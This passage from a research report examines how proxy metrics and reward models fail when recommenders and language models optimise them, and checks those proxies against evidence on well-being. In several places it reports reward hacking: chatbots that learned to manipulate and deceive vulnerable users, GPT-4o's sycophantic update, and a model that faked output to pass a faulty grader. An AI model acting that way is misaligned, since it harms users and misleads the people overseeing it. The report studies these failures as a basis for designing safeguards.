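variance of one trial / K + (distortion from reward bias)²

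More trials shrink the variance term but do nothing to the distortion.

Suppose a documentary is truly 0.2 points better for a user than a clip, and each proxy reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the chance that the documentary gets the higher average proxy score, first with random error alone and then if the proxy also overrates clips by 0.3 points.

| Readings of each video | Random error only | Clips also overrated by 0.3 |
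|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 92% | 24% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 8% |

With the biased proxy, more data makes the service more likely to choose wrongly.

Much of the error in a learned proxy is probably of this kind. If an imputation model overestimates how much Ana likes true-crime videos, it will do so every time it scores one, so the error won't cancel for her even if it cancels against other users' errors in a population average. Survey answers can also contain shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when raters' momentary state shifts their ratings in one direction, a reward model is likely to learn the shift as if it were a real preference. If most users answer the video service's questions late at night, for example, its proxy may learn what they like when they are tired.

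*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error by training language models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty marker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final performance. The results were similar when the marker consistently rejected correct answers written in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. When it consistently accepted certain wrong answers, performance either stopped improving too early or collapsed. For example, one model learned to write code-like text with made-up results because the marker accepted anything containing the word "python". The overall error rate at the start didn't predict which of these outcomes would occur.

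*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), an experiment with language models, also found that rewarding wrong answers did much more damage than failing to reward right ones, even when the total amount of error was the same. Well-being doesn't have correct answers as arithmetic does, but a recommender could face a similar asymmetry. If a proxy underrates a good video, the user misses one of many good videos, but if it overrates a harmful kind of video, the policy will keep showing it.

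The distinction also affects how a service should spend its survey budget. Timor and colleagues show that when errors are purely random, the best measure is the one with the lowest product of cost and noise variance. A single question about life satisfaction has a reliability of 0.72, and the five-item scale has a reliability of 0.84. These imply noise variances of 0.39 and 0.19 times the true variance. If we use the number of questions each person answers in place of cost, the products are 0.39 for the single question and 0.95 for the full scale. Asking one question of five times as many people is therefore a better use of respondents' time, unless the single question is biased in a way that the longer scale corrects.

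### Users for whom the proxy is backwards

A proxy can be accurate on average and still seriously harm a minority of users. Suppose its correlation with the long-term outcome is 0.6 for 95% of users and −0.6 for the other 5%, perhaps because long sessions mean enjoyment for most people and compulsion for a few. The average correlation is 0.54. With ten options to choose from, the average gain is 0.83σ, which would look like a clear success in an A/B test. But the minority would be 0.92σ worse off than if the service had picked at random.

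The options' effects may also vary more for these users. If they vary three times as much as for other people, each of these users loses 2.8σ, but the average gain is still 0.74σ.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training chatbots on simulated user feedback can produce harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. It also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. These cases are a reason to check vulnerable groups separately, although they don't establish that the optimisation caused the harm.

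Such checks are difficult for the video service. If 5% of users are vulnerable, they give about 250 of its quarterly answers, or 125 in each half of an A/B test. The service would have an 80% chance of detecting harm to them only if the harm averaged about 0.6 points. It would also have to know who they are, which may require intimate data. Where the service has reason to doubt the proxy for some group, it can use the option that is best on average for that group, since even a random pick is better than a proxy that tends to favor the worse option.

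### A newspaper's personal discounts

The best real-world test of using a surrogate index to choose for each person is *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, in which Yang, Eckles, Dhillon and Aral chose which digital subscribers to the Boston Globe should get a discount. A discount loses money if the subscriber would have stayed anyway, so the right choice differs between subscribers.

The first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers. The newspaper randomly chose 806 of them, with higher odds for people who seemed likely to cancel, and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The team built the index from six months of revenue and the number of articles each person read in each of 20 sections of the website. The resulting policy gave discounts to 21% of subscribers. According to the index, it would earn $40 more per subscriber over three years than giving no discounts,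 with a 95% confidence interval of $10 to $75.

After 18 months, the team could compare a policy learned from the index with one learned from actual revenue. The index-based policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more. This rules out a very large loss but not a moderate one.

The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, only five percentage points more than if each had independently given discounts to about 21% of people. The policy learned from actual revenue is also quite noisy because only 806 people received the discount, so disagreeing with it isn't necessarily a mistake.

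Yang and colleagues also prove that choosing well requires less accuracy than estimating effects well. For a yes-or-no decision, the index produces the best policy if it gets the sign of each person's effect right, even if it gets the size of every effect wrong. With several options, it has to put them in the right order, and the size of the errors matters more. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop noted that an effect can keep its sign over time but change enough in size to alter a decision.

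When a company can treat only a limited number of people, the proxy must also rank them in the right order. Xu and colleagues examined an advertising data set with 25 million users, using website visits as a proxy for purchases. Their estimates imply that if the advertiser could reach 5% of users, targeting on visits would lose 24% to 32% of the purchases that the best targeting would have added. If it could reach 20%, the loss would be 7% to 15%. They describe the losses as small, which is true in absolute terms because few people buy anything.

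Newer methods estimate how long-term effects vary between individuals or small groups. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) does this with the same two kinds of data as the surrogate index, and still relies on the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. When those assumptions fail, the resulting errors can cancel out between groups in a population average, but they remain in the estimates used to choose for one person.

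The Boston Globe case was favourable for a proxy because early revenue is part of later revenue and the newspaper made only one decision per subscriber in each experiment. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* points out that almost all research on surrogates concerns a single intervention, whereas a reinforcement learning system keeps making decisions after the early measurements end.

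### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A proxy that ranks every option correctly can still be a poor reward for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward gives nearly the same score to all the responses a language model is likely to produce, training will be very slow, however accurate the reward is.

Suppose a policy shows two videos equally often. In the simplest form of training, the push towards the better one is a quarter of the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, the push is 0.15. If they are 0.82 and 0.80, it is 0.005, so training starts 30 times more slowly. A satisfaction proxy could easily cause this slow start. Even if its scores range from 0 to 1 over the whole catalogue, most of that range might lie between terrible videos and acceptable ones, with almost equal scores for all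 the videos the policy would realistically show.

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model to represent people's true preferences, then trained a language model with several substitute rewards. Five substitutes ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own responses correctly. Another ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses very similar scores. The model improved significantly more slowly with this reward than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect rewards worked better than training on the true preferences directly.

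Accuracy still mattered. An average of the reward's accuracy and variance was the best predictor of early improvement, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for variance alone. These figures are rough because the comparison included only a handful of rewards. With longer training, the imperfect rewards also stopped helping sooner than the true one.

The problem doesn't arise when a system only scores a list and picks the top item. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward is always best for choosing among several finished responses. Only the order matters there, as in the gain formula. A service could therefore use a proxy whose scores vary little to sort its candidates, but the same proxy might be almost useless for training a policy.

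Their results also show why a company should measure accuracy on the options its own system produces. A reward model trained entirely on responses from an existing data set correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that data set, but only 59% of pairs from the model it was meant to train. The video service should likewise test its proxy on the videos its current policy would consider for each user, and again after the policy changes.

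## What happens to a proxy once a system optimises it?

A proxy usually becomes less accurate once a system optimises it. Before deployment, the video service can test its proxy only on the videos its current policy shows. Training then moves the policy towards videos the proxy scores highly, including those it overrates. If the service optimises the proxy hard enough, users' well-being may stop improving or get worse while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it.

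### High scores contain more error

Suppose a video's score is its true effect on a user's well-being plus an unrelated error. The true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the errors 0.17, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and correlate at 0.5 with the true effects. If both follow a bell curve and the errors average zero, a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the true effect we should expect behind a given score:

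expected true effect = average effect + (score − average score) × variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

The fraction is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or one quarter. The best of 100 videos scores about 0.50 points above average, so its true effect is about 0.125 above average and the rest is error. A service that took the scores at face value would expect four times the benefit it gets. But a higher score still means a better video on average, so this kind of error makes the gains smaller than expected but doesn't turn them into losses.

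Errors are worse when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The table simulates this with a fault that raises the score of one video in 1,000 by a random amount between 5 and 50 points. The service always picks the video with the highest score.

| Videos to choose from | True gain, normal errors | True gain, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
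| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

If a proxy's errors are normally distributed, choosing from more videos always helps. If the errors are instead rare faults that inflate a video's score, a large enough set almost always includes a faulty video, which gets chosen although it is no better than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, items with extremely high scores are on average no better than items picked at random. This is because such a score is far more likely to come from a huge error on an ordinary item than from real quality.

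Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, which score chatbot answers. Most of the scores looked close to a bell curve, which suggests that the errors are too. Viewing time might fit a bell curve less well, since someone who falls asleep with autoplay on can log eight hours.

Thin-tailed errors don't guarantee good results either, because the errors may depend on the true values. For example, a proxy might be right on average at every level of quality but very noisy for middling items. Middling items with large positive errors would then score higher than the best items.

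### Items and users outside the test

A learned proxy also relies on patterns that may hold only in its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, beyond the point where extra length helps.

A low average error doesn't prevent this. Suppose the video service's proxy overrates one kind of video by 2 points and is exactly right about the rest. If that kind makes up 1 in every 1,000 videos the old policy shows, the average error is 0.002 points. A new policy that maximises the proxy may show only that kind, which would raise the average error to 2 points. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a related proof by Zhu and co-authors that a policy trained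 on a reward estimate can fail even when the estimate converges on the true reward. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which marks down options with little data, succeeds if the data cover the relevant choices.

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation carefully in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against each one, and checked the results with the large model. The true score first rose and then fell. When the system simply picked the highest-scoring of several answers, the true gain followed

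gain = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants for each reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved. To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier each choice has become and average it over the new policy's choices. A policy that goes from 90% clips and 10% documentaries to half of each has a KL divergence of 0.51.

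By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and finds that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these methods well.

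Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their model, no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable true score rose roughly in line with √log(M), although log(M) fitted nearly as well.

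This growth is so slow that, with p at 1, the formula gives only about 1.4 times as much gain for 500 times as much data. If something similar applied to survey answers, a year of the video service's surveys would allow only about 8% more improvement than one quarter of surveys. However, all the judgements in these experiments came from another model, so the exact numbers may not apply to people.

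A policy can also target the people for whom a proxy is wrong. In some tests in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, but the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

### Leaving out something that matters

Even perfectly measured proxies can do harm if they omit part of the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100 in the model.

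The table adds invented starting values and assumes that no amount can fall below zero. The true value is the sum of all four.

| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy benefits everyone at first because the system had been neglecting revenue and quality. Later, each small gain in the proxy reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth. A short A/B test at the start would have shown a real improvement.

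Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in a broad class of cases, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective for long enough leaves people worse off than at the start. The harm has no limit if the omitted attributes can fall without limit. The proof requires that very lopsided outcomes always have low value, and that improving one attribute uses up resources that another needs. The second condition is plausible for a video service, since an extra hour of viewing takes time from sleep, work or friends. But the theorem concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, and a service that stops early may keep most of the benefit.

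### A recommender that changes its users

Recommendations can also change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system rewarded for long-term engagement has an incentive to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They simulated users who gradually adapt their preferences to what they expect to see, and compared a reinforcement learner with a myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice.

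The table shows how well the chosen items matched three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The last column is for a reinforcement learner rewarded equally for all three.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | With all three rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
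| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning performed best when judged by the users' current tastes and worst by the other two standards. A satisfaction survey would probably have missed the poor performance, because by then the users liked what they were getting.

The third system gave up some engagement and did much better on the other measures, which isn't surprising because it was trained on them. More usefully, the method still worked when the team trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, without access to their true preferences, though that model assumed a known rule for how preferences lead to choices.

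Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender, so it shows what could happen but not how often it does. They also don't claim that people's original tastes are the right standard. Tastes change for good reasons, and a recommender that prevented this would be a poor one.

### Designers who move the metric

Product teams can break a proxy without any machine learning. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, gives the example of the app's liked songs. When a listener finds a song they love and likes it, they will probably come back to play it. But a team could raise likes by making the like button bigger or animating it, without improving the music. Schultzberg has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% and later find that the north star metric had barely moved.

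Extra likes could reduce retention if people returned to a library full of songs they didn't much care for. Because teams are reviewed quarterly, they may be praised for improving the proxy and move to other work before the long-term results arrive. Creators can also have an incentive to use misleading titles when a platform rewards clicks.

Predictions of a user's lifetime value are vulnerable too. If the model weights likes heavily, a team that raises likes also raises predicted value. Schultzberg recommends showing teams what goes into the prediction and tracking each part separately, because a rise in only one part is suspicious.

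### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. However, people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

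OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test used metrics such as thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the new reward.

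OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and hasn't isolated how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, though a user may stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that always agrees. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that sycophantic answers make people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict, an effect that a rating of the conversation wouldn't capture.

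### Keeping the policy close to what was tested

The most common remedy during training is to penalise the policy for moving too far from an earlier one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) provides a theory for this penalty. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations and choices that arise under a base policy, such as the service's current recommender. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

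One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when the cars behave like human drivers. But a system that maximises average speed learns to block the motorway's entry ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway and leaves the drivers on the ramps stuck there indefinitely.

If r is the correlation under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

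gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much more often the new policy produces situations and choices that were rare under the old one. It penalises large departures much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a video becomes 100 times likelier to appear, χ² counts that as about 100 and KL as 4.6, the logarithm of 100.

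This guarantee is hard to use with a weak proxy. A policy can't raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, the right-hand side is positive only if the policy achieves more than 95% of that maximum. With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is 44%.

The team tested several kinds of limit in simulations. In the table, higher numbers are better and each column has its own units. The limit in the third row uses KL to restrict how much the policy's choices change in each situation. The limit in the fourth row uses χ² and also restricts changes in the situations the policy brings about.

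| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic restrictions | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, limit on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, limit on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In all three settings, optimising the proxy without a limit was far worse than doing nothing. Limiting only the choices can also fail, as the insulin example shows. Giving slightly less insulin each time has effects that build up until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. A recommender that keeps people up ten minutes later each night could do similar damage, even if each of its choices looks ordinary.

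These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the table reports results for the limit strength that gave the best true reward. The video service can barely measure true well-being, so it would have to set the limit with much less information.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they suspected this depended on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that no KL limit, however strict, is safe against heavy-tailed errors. A policy can raise the average reward by very occasionally picking an item with an enormous score, while leaving nearly all its other choices unchanged and barely increasing the KL divergence. Capping the rewards prevents this but also hides real extremes.

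A limit on the average change can also leave some users unprotected. An average KL limit of 0.1 would allow a divergence of 5 for 2% of users if nothing changed for the rest. With a divergence of 5, the policy could show those users only videos that used to make up 0.7% of their recommendations. The service should therefore limit the change for each user, especially if it suspects that the proxy fails for a minority.

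### Fresh surveys, holdouts and extra proxies

Another remedy is to move the policy a short distance, survey people about its new recommendations, retrain the proxy and repeat. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, updating the objective as circumstances change can produce lasting gains where a fixed objective would fail. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total movement into k rounds would add β × d × log(k) to the true score, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount. They didn't test this prediction, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last.

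Satisfaction surveys suit this approach because answers arrive every day, but well-being surveys would give the video service only four rounds a year. New answers also can't correct a flaw in the question. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, asking them again will produce more of the same answers.

A long-running holdout group lets a team measure the long-term outcome directly. Schultzberg reports that after an A/B test, Spotify often gives the new version to 90% of users and keeps 10% on the old one for several weeks to measure outcomes such as six-week retention. This can reveal delayed harm and changes in users that a short test would miss.

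For well-being, the check would be slow. If the video service held back 10% of its users and surveyed at random, about 500 of its 5,000 quarterly answers would come from the holdout. The service would then have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.23 points in a quarter, or 0.12 points after a year. Drawing half of the survey sample from the holdout would reduce the quarterly loss it could detect with the same probability to 0.14 points. That would be enough to catch a large loss like the one in the autoplay example, but not a slow decline.

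Schultzberg also recommends using several dissimilar proxies, because inflating all of them without creating real value is harder. Combining them helps most when their errors are independent. Aouad and colleagues note earlier findings that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation, though according to the title of one study they cite, this does not eliminate reward hacking.

Extra proxies won't help if they all miss the same thing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the true value eventually fell whichever two of the four attributes the system optimised. A service that rewards clicks, viewing time and likes still doesn't measure users' sleep. The service may also do better to keep one good measure out of the reward, as Kuaishou's later system does with questionnaire answers.

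### An engagement module and a brake

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) build two opposing proxies into the recommender in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. One module earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. Both are bandits that give more weight to recent results, so they can adapt as the user changes.

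The researchers tested the system on simulated users who combine habit with planning:

value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

A user with a low β acts mostly out of habit. Brief sessions on the simulated platform can turn into long ones, which have harmful after-effects. The team ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and compared the system with one made of two engagement modules.

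When most content was addictive, users of the engagement-only system mostly became addicted, which in the simulation means repeatedly choosing short-term rewards over better long-term ones. Adding the second module led more users to alternate between social media and healthy activities, but over time many left the platform entirely. Slowing the engagement module's learning made the balance more stable. The best version let both modules learn from every interaction, and it substantially reduced addiction across all user types. It also worked with 16 content options instead of 4.

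The idea is promising, but the problem is much easier in the simulation than on a real platform. The designers defined long sessions as harmful, so the second module had a nearly perfect proxy for harm. On the video service, the same long session can be good for one user and bad for another, so a module that treated every long session as harmful would fail some users. Livella and colleagues acknowledge that their users are synthetic and simplified, and that addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

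## Has any proxy been validated against well-being itself?

No published study has shown that using an individual-level proxy to choose recommendations improves people's well-being. Companies have tested their proxies against retention, plays or users' answers about single items. Even when Meta asked users whether they intended to return, it checked their answers only against next-day viewing.

A full test needs a randomised change to what people see, a proxy measured soon afterwards, and well-being measured later. Researchers have run several experiments with the randomised change and the later well-being measure. Some also logged candidate proxies such as time spent, but nobody appears to have published a check of whether these predicted the effect on well-being. Companies may have checked this privately.

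### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments took people off a platform altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone went through deactivation.

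At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the team adjusted for the study's many other outcomes. The average change in the answers was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". On the video service's scale, where a standard deviation is 2 points, the Facebook effect would be 0.12 points. The service's quarterly survey can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 0.14 points, so it would probably not detect an effect of this size.

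Time on the platform would have been a misleading proxy here, since it fell sharply while mood improved. But leaving a platform is an extreme change, so the result doesn't show that a new ranking that adds five minutes a day makes people feel worse. Participants also moved about three quarters of their former Facebook time, and all of their former Instagram time, to other apps. The effects are therefore relative to whatever replaced each platform, which the platform's own logs don't record.

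Heavy users did not benefit significantly more from leaving than light users, so baseline use was not a clear guide to who would benefit. When Allcott and colleagues estimated the effects from correlations in their data instead of from the random assignment, their estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. A proxy trained on ordinary logs relies on the same kind of correlation.

The largest gain in any subgroup was 0.111 standard deviations, among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. This suggests that effects differ between people, but the team had not planned that comparison in advance.

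Meta ran a similar study in 2020 and did not publish it. According to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings come from school districts that are suing Meta, and they allege that the company stopped the project because it disliked the results. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman said the method was flawed. In a reply quoted by LegalReader, he called the study a pilot that had failed to overcome expectation effects, meaning that people may feel better after quitting because they expect to. That is a reasonable concern in any study where participants know what has changed. The reported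 findings don't show whether any engagement metric tracked the change in mood.

### Changing what people see

A recommender needs evidence about different feeds, and the closest attempt to provide it is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better ranking algorithms for social media. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five of these algorithms on 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension changed the posts participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. Participants answered the WHO-5 well-being questions at sign-up, before the election and in January.

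The average effect of the five algorithms on well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. An average effect as large as that of leaving Facebook is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out smaller ones. It also changed feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

The team logged easily collected measures for the same people, so the experiment has all the parts of a validation study. The table shows each algorithm's effects, with asterisks marking those significant at the 5% level. "Experiences" is an index of four questions, such as whether the person had recently made a meaningful connection on the platform or seen something that affected them badly.

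| Change to the feed | Minutes per day | Likes, shares and other actions per day | Experiences (SD) | Well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts moved up | −0.26 | +0.05 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Constructive posts moved up, toxic ones down | −0.06 | +0.19 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Political posts replaced with ones that challenge stereotypes | +0.06 | +0.64* | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Political posts replaced with ones both parties would value | −0.30* | −0.55* | −0.010 | −0.013 |
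| News from reliable outlets added | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.068* | −0.016 |

Posts that challenged stereotypes raised the number of actions by about 11%, yet people reported worse experiences, so the two proxies disagree. We can't tell from the last column which one better tracks well-being. Each well-being estimate has a standard error of almost 0.03, and the five estimates differ from one another by less than we would expect from noise alone, so there were no detectable differences for even a perfect proxy to predict.

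The extension also put one survey question in participants' feeds each week, such as whether reading the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. Such a question could be a useful proxy for mood, but few people answered, and Stray and colleagues found no significant effects on any of the weekly questions.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a similar extension hid posts and comments that a classifier scored as toxic. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people whose feeds had been filtered this way, the opposite of what most people would expect. Hiding random posts had no such effect. The treated group also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers, which suggests that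 the filter also removed part of their social life.

A recommender that used low toxicity as its proxy for mental health would have made these users worse off. The same researchers note that leaving Facebook improved mood in earlier experiments, so a platform can harm users overall even if some of its unpleasant content benefits them.

This result needs to be replicated because the analysis included only 664 people. With a standard error of 0.05, an effect had to be about 0.14 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving toxic posts down and constructive ones up had almost no effect on well-being, although that is a milder change than hiding posts, and the questions differed between the two studies.

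Engagement might have been the better guide here. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that toxic content increases engagement, so hiding it would probably have reduced both engagement and mental health. But the team did not analyse engagement, and had no record of participants' behaviour before the experiment.

### What people say they want

Other experiments compare behaviour with people's considered preferences, which are closer to well-being than clicks are but still differ from it. Milli and co-authors (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and asked users about individual tweets. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. Stray and colleagues add that people in the same research felt angry or sad when they viewed recommended political tweets. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what users wanted from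 political content, though the study didn't measure their well-being over time.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some participants to cut their screen time and let some set limits on their own future use. Many people used the limits, and the effects of the temporary payments lasted after the payments stopped. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If that is roughly right, users would rather have spent nearly a third of their logged time differently, but that time isn't labeled in a platform's logs.

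### What validation would cost

The number of survey answers needed in each arm of an experiment depends on the size of the effect. If *d* is the effect in standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting it requires

answers per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

This is Chou's sample-size formula with a stricter threshold of 1.96, which allows for harm as well as benefit. The table's last column assumes that 2% of invited people respond, as in Google's and Kuaishou's surveys.

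| Effect (d) | Example | Answers per arm | Invitations per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Average psychological intervention, such as therapy or mindfulness | 215 | 11,000 |
| 0.06 | Leaving Facebook | 4,400 | 220,000 |
| 0.04 | Leaving Instagram | 9,300 | 470,000 |
| 0.01 | A modest ranking change (assumed) | 157,000 | 7.9 million |

The video service would have to invite 15.7 million people to detect an effect of 0.01, and it has ten million users.

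Recruitment has been at least this hard in real studies. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users and obtained 17,802 final answers, or one per 595 people, although many refused because they would have had to leave Facebook. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) estimated that recruiting and paying enough participants to test one algorithm would cost about $50,000. The team had no help from a platform and eventually contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, about $43 for each participant in the final sample. It needed so many people so quickly that it nearly exhausted the US market research industry for a few weeks. At $43 per participant, recruiting the two arms needed to detect an effect of 0.01 would cost over $13 million.

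Asking the same people before and after the change makes the estimates more precise. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the experiment needs only about half as many people. But people drop out between surveys. Of the 16,823 who completed the Challenge's baseline survey, 3,739 completed the last one.

Dropout can also bias the result. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, people who had stayed off the platform for six weeks were about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey. Allcott and colleagues judged that this was unlikely to change their results much, but the same difference would be a more serious problem for an effect of 0.01.

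Differences between people are even harder to measure. Detecting a gap of 0.06 between a change's effects on two halves of the users takes about 17,400 answers per arm, four times as many as detecting an average effect of 0.06. Detecting an effect of 0.06 on a vulnerable 5% of users takes about 87,000 answers per arm if the team can't identify those users before it sends the survey.

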